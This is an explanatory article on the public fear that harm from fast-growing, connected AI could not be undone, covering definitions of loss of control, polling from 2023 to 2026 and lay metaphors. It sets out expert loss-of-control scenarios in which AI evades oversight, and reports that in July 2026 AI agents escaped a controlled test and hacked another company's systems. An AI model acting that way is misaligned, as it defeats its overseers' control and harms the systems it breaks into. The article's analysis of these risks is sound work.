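# The public worry that harm from fast-growing, connected AI cannot be undone

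## What exactly is the worry?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that usually take human intelligence, such as writing text, programming or recognising what is in a picture. Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in 2022, most public attention has gone to general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks. Many people who do not work on AI worry that it has grown too fast, is connected to everything, and could do harm that nobody could stop, repair or explain.

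The public worry runs roughly like this. A few years ago AI programs could barely keep up a conversation, and now they pass exams and write software. Companies have connected them to the internet, to phones and offices, and perhaps to banks and power stations. If one of them went wrong, or if somebody set one to do harm, the damage would spread widely before anyone noticed, and by then it would be too late to undo. Nobody would be able to tell which program did it or whose fault it was.

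People express parts of this worry in their own words. In April 2026 the pollster YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask British adults what they would tell the heads of AI companies. The respondents opted in, so they are not representative of the country. A man in Scotland compared AI to water, which he enjoys drinking but would not want to see coming at his house as a tsunami. "It's about scale, intensity, and control," he said.

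### The basic terms

An AI model is the trained program that produces the output. Developers run a training procedure over huge quantities of text, images or other data instead of writing the model's behaviour line by line. The procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model until its outputs improve. These strengths are numbers, often billions of them, called the model's weights, and they are stored in a file. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model.

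Many companies keep their models' weights on their own machines and let customers send requests, so they can still change or withdraw a model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them. Hosting sites can take the file down, but they cannot delete the copies people have already saved.

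On its own, a model only turns an input into an output. It cannot open a web page or move money. To let it do these things, developers wrap it in other software. The model produces text that names an action, such as a search or a command. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. The web browser, payment form and command line are the model's tools, and a model set up to act over many steps in this way is an AI agent. Manus, a commercial agent, can search the web, develop software and buy things online.

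"Connected to the internet" describes a set of tools that somebody switched on, and those tools vary widely between products. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI system's access (the channels through which it can affect the world) from its permissions (what it has authority to do through them). They separate both from how critical the surroundings are; an energy grid is more critical than a shop's help page. A customer-service chatbot and an agent with its own cloud-computing account could run on the same model and differ greatly in how much damage they could do.

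A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching outside systems, but an agent whose job is to act in the world cannot do that job inside one.

Attribution means establishing what caused a harm, which system was involved and who is responsible for it. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. For example, a customer may know that a bank's chatbot gave her bad advice, while the bank's engineers cannot explain why the model produced it and the lawyers cannot agree whether the bank or the model's developer should pay.

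The worry covers both misuse, which is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, and harm an AI system does without being told to. The everyday argument usually doesn't distinguish between them.

### Five claims, and what leans on what

Taken apart, the argument contains five claims:

1. Speed: AI has become very capable very fast.
2. Connection: it is connected to the internet and to other systems.
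3. Spread: harm from it would spread before anyone noticed.
4. Permanence: nobody could undo the harm.
5. Untraceability: nobody could say what or who caused it.

The claims about speed and connection describe the present, so evidence can more or less settle them now. The other claims are about what would happen if something went badly wrong.

A technology can improve quickly from one year to the next, and a harm can spread quickly from one computer to another, but neither implies the other. A computer virus that took years to write could spread around the world in an afternoon. Fast AI progress therefore supports the rest of the worry less than it seems to. Its stronger link to harm is that it leaves less time for the people who are supposed to catch problems. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their risks comes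 in slowly, so policymakers must either act on thin evidence or wait and leave society exposed. If AI progress stalled tomorrow, the people who build defences would gain time, but the systems already in use could still do damage.

The claim about spread depends much more on connection. Harm from a model without tools spreads only as far as people act on its output or pass it on. That can still be far, since a chatbot needs no tools to give the same wrong medical advice to a million users. Connection is also not enough by itself, because the links that spread harm also carry warnings. A bank can flag a strange payment within seconds because its computers are connected. The claim holds only if the harm spreads faster than it is detected, which will depend on the harm.

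Harm can spread widely and still be reversible. A faulty software update can reach millions of machines in an hour, and its maker can withdraw it by evening. By contrast, a single death from a wrong dose is permanent even though it does not spread. Harm that spreads widely does take more work to repair, because there are more places to clean up.

Untraceability is the least closely related to the other concerns. An office can restore wiped files from a backup without learning who wiped them. Identifying a culprit, even one who confesses, doesn't make the harm repairable. Attribution matters to the rest of the argument when a harm is still going on, because stopping it requires knowing which system to switch off. This is harder when several agents work together. Bengio and colleagues note that in such settings it may be difficult to identify when and how a failure occurred.

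The full conclusion, that fast-growing and connected AI could do harm which nobody catches, repairs or explains, is true only if all five claims are true. Its probability is therefore the product of five probabilities, each being the chance that a claim is true given the ones before it. Someone who is certain about speed and connection, and thinks each of the other three claims is as likely as not, should give the full conclusion a one in eight chance (½ × ½ × ½).

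This is a fair but limited point against the argument. People who worry are saying that such harm *could* happen, and a one-in-eight chance of something irreparable would alarm most people. Refuting one claim also tends to leave a smaller worry in place. For instance, if investigators could always trace the harm to its source, the victims would know whom to blame but might still have lost everything.

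### Three senses of "cannot be undone"

Harm is irreversible when the earlier state cannot be restored, or when restoring it would take more money or effort than anyone can or will spend. In everyday speech, "cannot be undone" has a slightly broader meaning that covers three situations.

Sometimes it is physically impossible to restore what was lost, as when a house fire burns the only letters a woman had from her dead mother.

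Sometimes restoration is physically possible but too expensive. After a bad crash, a garage could rebuild the car, but the work would cost more than the car is worth, so the insurer writes it off. If repairs were cheap enough or the car were valuable enough, it would be repaired instead.

Sometimes harm can be repaired, even completely, but too late to help the victim. For example, a thief might empty the account holding the money for a couple's house deposit. The bank refunds every penny six weeks later, but by then the seller has sold the house to someone else.

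Released model weights are a good test of these distinctions. Bengio and colleagues call the release of an open-weight model irreversible, and in practice it is. Every copy could in principle be deleted, but nobody can find all the copies or make their owners delete them. Undoing the release is therefore so difficult that it hardly differs from impossible. The release is an irreversible step rather than a harm in itself, and whether any harm follows depends on what the model can do and who uses it.

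"Undoing" a harm can also mean either stopping it or repairing it. An engineer can stop a misbehaving agent by shutting it down, but that doesn't return the money it sent or make the messages it published private again.

### Control over what?

People talk about "loss of control" over at least three things: a particular AI system, the spread of the technology as a whole, and their own lives. They often switch from one to another within a few sentences.

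*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota whose main concern was job losses, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. He then mentioned the killer robots in the film *The Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." The film's robots have escaped everyone's control, whereas a self-driving truck that took Theusch's job would be working as its owner intended. Theusch would have lost control over his own working life, and even a perfectly reliable off switch in the truck would not restore it.

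Kelly Opp, a retirement-age woman in Albuquerque who spoke to the same reporters, said of the technology's spread that once the ball is rolling, "it progresses fast on its own". But she added that the speed did not really bother her. She accepts much of what frightens other people, that the technology has its own momentum, without being alarmed by it. This is some evidence that people do, in practice, accept some of these claims without accepting the others.

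The phrase also comes up in cases of misuse. One man in the YouGov interviews described how a scammer could copy a child's voice to send a parent a false alert, then said he was "also concerned about the potential loss of control". He may have been starting a new thought, but if he meant the scam, the AI system in his example is under the scammer's control throughout. In another answer from Scotland, the respondent compared AI's destructive potential to that of nuclear weapons and objected to private companies holding something with that potential. This objection is about who has control, which presupposes that somebody does.

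### The definition in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues use the phrase much more narrowly. Their chapter on the subject describes loss of control scenarios as those in which one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Their summary and glossary instead use the wording "with no clear path to regaining control". A scenario with a clear but extremely costly path to regaining control would fit the chapter's wording but not the glossary's.

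They also set out three conditions for such a scenario. The AI systems must be able to undermine human control, for example by evading oversight and carrying out long plans. They must be inclined to use those capabilities that way, either because someone directed them to or because training left them with goals their developers never intended. And people must have deployed them with enough access to do harm. The authors judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities, but they relied on evidence published before December 2025, so their judgement cannot settle whether systems in late 2026 still lack them. They report that experts disagree deeply about how likely the scenarios are. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never develop the required capabilities or that monitoring will catch the danger first.

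Everyday use differs from this in several ways, most importantly in that you can lose control and then regain it. A driver who skids on ice has lost control of the car, but may have it back two seconds later. Bengio and colleagues build the difficulty of regaining control into the definition, which partly settles whether "loss of control" in their sense can be reversed. Their "extremely costly or impossible" also covers only two of the three everyday senses of "cannot be undone", leaving out the one illustrated by the couple who lost the house.

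The definition also excludes ordinary malfunctions and passive loss of control, which the paper treats separately. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer steer. This exclusion makes the expert term harder to match to public fears, because Theusch was probably describing something closer to passive loss of control than to anything involving an escaped machine.

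Specialists do not agree on what "loss of control" means either. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared definitions from laws, research papers and other industries and found no shared definition. The one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that control is lost permanently. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include a system that merely "behaves contrary to its instruction", which comes close to the everyday meaning. According to a summary by Apollo Research, the organisation behind the comparison, some definitions implicitly include failures that already occur, while others implicitly reserve the term for highly advanced or even superintelligent AI.

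Stix and colleagues propose sorting cases into three grades by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, by which they mean human extinction. Most of the public argument described above seems to belong in the bounded grade. But the grades measure harm on a national scale, so an agent that emptied one family's savings would count as a deviation, even if the family never recovered the money.

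The everyday argument also imagines a sudden event, with the damage done before anyone notices. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* instead treats loss of control as a scale of levels, and describes it as likely to emerge gradually as models gain influence over social, economic and other decisions. If that is right, there would be time to notice, provided that somebody was watching for the right signs.

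## How many people hold this worry, and has it grown?

Pollsters have asked about parts of this worry many times, but apparently never about all of it. Most of the surveys are American, and the most useful ones date from 2026. Nearly all are representative, meaning that the pollster either chose the sample to match the adult population or weighted the answers to match it. Each survey has 1,000 to 3,500 respondents, so chance can shift a result by two to four percentage points, and small differences between polls mean little.

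### Speed

Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked Americans about the pace of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% about right and 8% too slow.

Other pollsters got nearly the same answer earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults chose "too quickly" in a February survey, while 19% were content with the pace and 16% were unsure. YouGov (2026), polling for *The Economist* between 29 May and 1 June, got 65%. It had got 71% on a similar question three weeks earlier. Opinion is unlikely to have shifted six points in three weeks and then held steady all summer, so the difference probably comes from the wording.

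People who say AI is advancing "too fast" are objecting to its pace, and they need not be impressed by its abilities. In the same YouGov poll, 43% rated AI's thinking and reasoning as worse than a human's, 21% as about the same and 17% as better. The 43% and the share who call AI too fast add up to more than 100%, so at least some people must hold both views. Asking whether AI has advanced faster than expected comes closer to testing the claim that it has become very capable very fast. In March, a slight majority said it had, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

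The polls differ on who worries most. In the AP-NORC survey, about three-quarters of Democrats called the pace too fast, against about half of Republicans, and people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. In YouGov's poll four months earlier, the parties were only five points apart (71% and 66%), and adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to say the pace was about right. The party gap may have widened over the summer, while President Trump was arguing against any slowdown. The pollsters' different methods may also explain it, and two polls are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

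### Control and connection

About 8 in 10 respondents to the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. This figure measures what people want rather than how many are worried. Few people would call human control unimportant, even if they thought there was no danger of losing it.

Questions about what people fear are more informative. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would misuse the models. Quinnipiac University Poll asked respondents to choose between the two fears in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September under the same title as its March release. Humans using AI to do harm worried 52% more, while 33% were more worried about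 autonomous AI agents and 12% gave no opinion.

In the Quinnipiac poll, a third of Americans picked AI acting on its own as their fear, while the CBS poll from a week earlier found that more than half fear it. Both results can be right, because Quinnipiac respondents could pick only one answer, and many of those who picked misuse are presumably afraid of autonomous agents too.

No poll asks whether AI is connected to too many things. The nearest evidence is in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which reports a poll of 2,545 adults that ABC, the *Washington Post* and the pollster Ipsos ran on 9–13 October. In it, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, including majorities in every party and age group. In the same poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, which is a passive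 loss of control. That is nearly twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction (33%).

Much of the public's concern is about even more ordinary harms. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports surveys that asked people how AI was likely to affect 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Privacy and data security had the worst result, with 69% expecting a negative effect and 6% a positive one. Medical research had the best, with 57% expecting a positive effect. The centre asked about some areas in spring and others in summer, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the gap between the best and worst results is far too large for the timing to matter. People who expect AI to harm privacy and data security don't seem to dislike everything about the technology.

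### Survival

Several American polls from 2026 asked about the end of humanity, and their headline figures differ greatly. Quinnipiac polled 1,202 adults on 24–27 September. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) printed the survey's figures. YouGov's poll of late May and early June asked respondents whether they agreed with a claim about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without telling them it came from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

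| What respondents chose or agreed with | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | The Blaze |
| Very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| At least a significant risk that AI will destroy humanity | 37% | The Blaze |
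| A high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% | ABC News |
| If anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | 22% | YouGov |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | The Blaze |

Sorted this way, the polls agree more than their headlines suggest. About one in five Americans think catastrophe is nearly certain, at least if superintelligence arrives. Somewhat more than a third consider the danger serious. Another large group is uneasy but doesn't think the danger is great, and whether a poll reports a calm or frightened public depends mostly on whether it counts this group as worried. YouGov concluded from its 22% that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat, while Quinnipiac put 73% in its headline.

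Newspapers can add to the confusion. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", but only 26% chose that option, while 63% chose it or something worse.

People can also be concerned about something they think is unlikely. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned about it, so the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned may include many who think survival is very likely. When YouGov asked Americans in April 2023 about several possible causes of human extinction, at least four others concerned more people than AI did.

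### Permanence, the missing question

No representative survey seems to have asked people whether harm from AI could be undone, whether it would spread before anyone noticed, or whether anyone could trace it. Of the argument's five claims, pollsters have measured belief in the one about speed fairly directly and come close to measuring belief in the one about connection.

The survival questions cover extinction, the most extreme permanent harm, but not smaller ones such as wiped records, lost savings or a patient harmed by a wrong dose. A person could find the idea of extinction absurd and still expect AI to do a great deal of irreparable damage, and no published percentage shows how many people hold this view.

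The closest thing to a survey on this worry is a reader poll that the *Epoch Times*, an American newspaper, ran in May 2026. The 1,063 respondents chose to take part, so the percentages describe only them. The newspaper asserted in its article that harm from AI could be irreversible, but gave no survey figure for this. On other questions, according to California Insider, 95% of respondents agreed that AI systems can be used to deliberately shape or distort information at scale, and 90% agreed that profit-driven AI companies can't be relied on to put truth and safety ahead of growth.

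The number of people who hold the whole argument still has an upper limit. They must accept every claim in it, so they cannot outnumber the people who accept the least popular one. If "too fast" stands in for the first claim, the limit in the United States is about 64%. The true share is probably well below that, since some of those people will reject a later claim, but existing polls don't show how far below.

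### How the question changes the answer

Some people agree with whatever survey statement they are reading, so statements that all point in one direction, like those quoted from the *Epoch Times*, will inflate agreement even among respondents who did not volunteer. YouGov's poll for *The Economist* mixed hopeful and critical statements, which makes the effect easier to spot. Majorities agreed with four of the five statements, all but Yudkowsky's. They agreed with Google's chief executive that AI will open up ways of doing things nobody can imagine today (65%) and with Pope Leo XIV that AI does not know what love or responsibility mean (83%). This suggests that people do read the statements, and that a claim has to be quite extreme before half of them will reject it.

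Removing the middle option has a large effect as well. In the October poll, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, which leaves almost nobody undecided. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% said a positive one, and the other half were not sure or did not answer. Ipsos took part in both polls, which were less than a month apart. Many people probably have no settled view and will lean towards "bad" if pressed, since half the country is unlikely to have made up its mind in that time.

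People give milder answers when surveys offer a long list of options. In a spring survey by YouGov (2026), 1,099 Americans could choose as many feelings about AI as they liked. The most common choice was "cautious" (54%), ahead of "concerned" (47%) and "skeptical" (38%).

A campaign group that sponsors a survey can also get a useful number without falsifying anything, because it decides which alternatives to put beside its own proposal. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey in which just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. In Public First's poll for Politico, 48% wanted a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, including a slowdown, and 30% chose to stop the development of powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. The surveys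 differ in date and in the kind of AI they cover, so comparing them cannot isolate the sponsor's influence.

### The trend since 2023

Because a question's wording affects the answers so much, only repeating the same question can show whether the worry has grown. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable public opinion data on AI is rare and that most surveys measure views at a single point in time.

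The best series comes from Pew, which has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) puts the share who were more concerned at 37% in November 2021, when the wording was slightly different, and 38% in December 2022. Nearly all of the increase came in the months after ChatGPT appeared, and by the summer of 2023 the share was 52%. It then stayed within two points of that level, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

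Two other survey series show opinion of AI worsening later. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of respondents who said AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%, as Bloomberg Law reported in *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The share who said the same about education rose from 54% to 64% over the same period (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In a yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University, nearly 4 in 10 adults now believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, according to Semafor. Young adults changed most, with the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who see more harm than good rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

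These results may be consistent with Pew's flat line, despite the apparent conflict. Pew's question has an easy middle option, which 37% chose in June 2026, and it doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Somebody who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could grow much more worried without changing their answer. The questions also cover different subjects. A person's overall feeling about AI can stay the same while they become more convinced that it will do harm in schools.

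On survival, YouGov has repeated one question for more than three years, asking Americans whether it concerns them that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, with an unusually large sample of 20,810, YouGov (2023) found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, which makes 46%. In November YouGov (2023) got 43%. By the turn of November and December 2024 the figure had fallen to 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults that MarketingProfs reported. YouGov then recorded an increase during 2025. (A question from March 2026, on which YouGov reported 41%, asks about "a technology" instead of AI, so it does not belong in the series.)

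YouGov's published comparison for September 2026 is by ideology. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports concern among 61% of liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and 44% of conservatives, compared with 45% in 2023. Unless moderates are much less worried than both groups, the national figure must be between 44% and 61%. This range is clearly above the late-2024 low, but it is harder to say whether the national figure is far above the 46% of April 2023.

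The fear of extinction therefore fell and then recovered, and the growth since 2023 has come from the left. A separate series shows how a national average can hide such shifts. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were confident, but the overall figure was still 46%.

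### Did opinion move after July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company knew at first. In early September, a researcher at Anthropic, a rival developer, publicly resigned over the danger of human extinction, and heads of AI companies then called for a slower pace. These events should have shifted public opinion on AI if any events can.

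The Annenberg panel provides a baseline from before most of this. It interviewed largely the same people in February–March and again between 16 June and 19 July. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so there may have been no change. The panel could detect changes in opinion, since opposition to new data centres nearby rose by almost 12 points between the same two waves. Individual answers about AI's impact changed more than the average did. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, so a fair number of people changed their minds in each direction within four months.

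The evidence after July is mixed. Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" figure was 55% in March and 53% in late September, which Quinnipiac calls little changed. The Reuters/Ipsos figure for negative impact rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since that series began in March. If the August sample was about as large as September's, chance alone would produce a three-point gap more than one time in ten. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, describes a rapid rise in concern. It found that 53% of Democrats considered AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

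In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, but the public's broad judgement of whether AI does good or harm seems hardly to have changed. Fear of the worst outcome may have grown, although YouGov's survival series was already rising in 2025, so that trend cannot be attributed to the events of the summer. Quinnipiac's 73% comes from a single poll taken at the height of the coverage, so it cannot show a trend. Another poll in a quieter month is needed to show how much of it lasts.

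### Other countries

There is less data from outside the United States. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, from September 2026, reports growing worry in Britain after a week of public warnings.

American opinion about AI is not representative of other countries. Pew surveyed people in 25 countries in the spring of 2025, and the median share who were more concerned than excited about AI was 34%. The share was highest in the United States (50%) and Italy, and lowest in South Korea (16%).

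### What experts answer

Pew also put that question to about 1,000 AI experts in the United States in 2024, most of whom it found through AI conference programmes. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, and 47% were more excited than concerned. Among the public that August, the figures were 51% and 11%. The experts who replied do not represent everyone in the field, and they answered two years before the events of 2026. People who have built a career on a technology also have reasons other than expertise to be excited about it.

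Insiders and outsiders differ much less on extinction. In YouGov's March 2026 poll about technology in general, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. In the late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs reported, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all respondents. But self-rated knowledge is a poor guide to expertise, and the Rutgers survey found a gap between what people know about AI and what they think they know.

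Some specialists are at least as alarmed as the public. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, The Straits Times reported in September 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which makes it one of the few surveys to mention permanence. The median answer was 5%. An expert who gives that answer could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that he was very concerned and tell YouGov that he disagreed with Yudkowsky. Wording affected the researchers' answers too. Between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was put.

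## How do people explain the worry, and what shapes their explanations?

People who tell a pollster that AI is moving "too fast" may have quite different ideas of what could go wrong. Researchers can find out by letting people answer in their own words, but they seldom do. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI from 2011 to 2025. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and only 8.4% on interviews. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can, was "almost absent" from the empirical studies. The evidence on how people explain the worry therefore comes from a few projects, in which researchers asked different groups different questions.

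### What people bring up themselves

In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask members of its UK panel what they would tell AI companies. The interviewer followed up on each person's answers, for up to 12 questions. YouGov completed 1,263 interviews and sorted the answers into 14 themes.

Productivity came up most, in 53% of the interviews, usually as a benefit. Misuse came up in 32%, jobs in 31%, and "safety and catastrophic risk" in 26%. This last theme covers weapons and military uses as well as loss of human control and extinction, so someone could be counted in the 26% without fearing that AI will escape human control. People who raised it mentioned it about six times each. That suggests more than a passing thought, although an AI interviewer that asks about whatever a person has just mentioned will tend to produce repeats. The respondents opted in, and the people who dislike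 AI most may well have declined to talk to an AI interviewer.

The man who compared AI to a tsunami also said that safe deployment could make it one of humanity's greatest achievements, and that unsafe deployment was "potentially apocalyptic". The respondent who compared it to nuclear weapons wanted a government or a strictly regulated non-profit organisation to hold it instead of private companies. Both men talk as if people still have a choice about AI. The nuclear comparison fits that view better, because owners can keep nuclear weapons locked away for decades, while nobody owns a tsunami or can call one back.

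Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) describes a representative survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. According to Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high, and an open-ended question asked this group for their main reason. The most common answer, from 27% of the group, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy. Another 18% cited harm to accurate information, 17% doubted people's ability to control AI, and 11% feared crime and other malicious uses.

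Seventeen per cent of 57% is just under 10%, so about one American adult in ten rated the risks high mainly because of concerns about control. Far more people say they fear uncontrolled AI when a pollster names it, and they may really worry about it even if it isn't the first risk they think of.

A man in his sixties in the control group wrote that "society will be too slow to regulate and control AI". He expected the technology to "outpace our ability to anticipate outcomes", both good and bad, but did not say whether people could repair the damage.

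Answers become more specific when people have a situation to think about. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers wrote 24 short scenarios based on publicly reported incidents. Each showed one of 12 ways that generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) or the people around it can fail. Eight specialists checked which failure each scenario illustrated. Most scenarios used an invented chatbot, Waso, so that opinions of ChatGPT would not affect the answers. In one scenario, a user cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks for recipes without nuts. In others, Waso gives legal or veterinary advice.

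Li and colleagues found that their participants could name a wide range of risks, whereas earlier research had suggested that many people know of only a narrow set. Most participants knew about failures that show up in the output, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They were often unaware of failures that begin with developers' earlier choices, such as how a company collects and uses data.

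This blind spot may help explain why AI can seem to act by itself. Someone who sees a dangerous recipe, but knows nothing about the data behind it or the decision to release the product, has little besides the machine to explain it. The study did not test this connection, but it would fit what people say about machines with a will of their own.

When the survey asked who should deal with the risks, many participants named governments and the industry, and many also named users and the public. On the separate question of who is to blame for harm, Li and colleagues cite research by Lima and colleagues in which people overwhelmingly held the developers or users of a harmful system responsible. So most people don't seem to start from the idea that AI harm is nobody's fault.

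### Four explanations of what could go wrong

The largest collection of lay explanations is the set of metaphors in *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans a month on Prolific for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked people to complete "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works, and told them that accuracy was not the point. After discarding answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's own, they sorted the remaining 11,790 metaphors into 20 groups, first with software and then by hand.

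Most of the answers were friendly or neutral, and few made frightening comparisons. Tools and brains each made up about 10% of the answers, and search engines made up 9%. Only one group, "thief", was cold on average, and it made up 0.5% of them. The metaphors also grew warmer over the period. All the answers predate the events of summer 2026.

The researchers describe their participants as nationally representative, but in several of the monthly samples fewer than 2% were 65 or older and about four in five had a college degree. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI and found that 14 claimed representative samples, but that the term had no consistent meaning. The metaphors are better evidence of the kinds of explanation people give than of how many people give each one.

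Across these projects, the frightening answers fall into roughly four kinds, which often overlap.

Some people think of AI as a force that has been released and cannot be put back. This explanation is older than ChatGPT. *Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reported on a representative survey of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. Most did not feel able to influence how AI develops. Asked why, one respondent wrote, "that shit's out of the bottle now". Another thought that technology would keep advancing whether the results were good or bad. In the American collection, someone compared AI to a runaway train and wrote, "we can't stop it at this point".

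In this explanation, the arrival of the technology is irreversible. The arrival of electricity is irreversible too, but few people consider it a disaster. The person who chose the runaway train thought that it set out with a good purpose and *might* crash into towns. These respondents do not explain why being unable to stop AI would mean being unable to repair any harm it does. Genie metaphors aren't always about release from the bottle, either. About 4% of the American metaphors involved genies, wizards or fortune tellers, and most of these were about the power to grant wishes or answer questions. One respondent chose the genie because it "does what it is told no matter the consequences", which describes an AI that obeys a careless user.

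A second explanation is that AI follows its own course. One American compared AI to a golem, a figure of Jewish legend that imitates life, and predicted that "it will inevitably turn on its creator and destroy them". Another expected AI to evolve into "something that eventually controls everything". When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, one respondent said they found it worrying and added, "feel we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over".

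This explanation comes closest to implying irreversible harm, because a machine that worked against its owners might also work against the repairs. For the harm to be permanent, though, the machine would also have to be strong enough to keep people from regaining control. The golem comparison implies such strength, because the creator is destroyed. Another participant likened AI to a dog that is usually gentle, "however, you don't know if it may suddenly bite". A dog also acts on its own, but its owner can probably regain control quickly, and most bites heal.

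Comparisons to a spreading infection are much harder to find, and none of the 20 groups of metaphors is about disease. The nearest answer in the American collection is another tsunami, which "hit suddenly and spread out fast". It describes how AI itself arrived rather than harm passing from one system to the next. About 2% of the answers likened AI to living things that grow and propagate, such as plants and ecosystems. Cheng and colleagues note that these can grow beyond human control, though one of their examples is a bonsai tree that cannot grow outside its pot.

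Some people describe false information somewhat like a contagion. A man in his thirties told Pew that "AI can create misinformation a lot faster than people can". In a separate set of interviews on how AI will change the United Kingdom over ten years, a woman told YouGov that AI would amplify the disinformation already dividing society. Both were talking about the volume of falsehood, and neither said that it would spread before anyone noticed. There is too little evidence to tell whether many people picture harm as contagious, or whether those who do think it is permanent. Harm that spreads like an infection need not be permanent, since people recover from infections.

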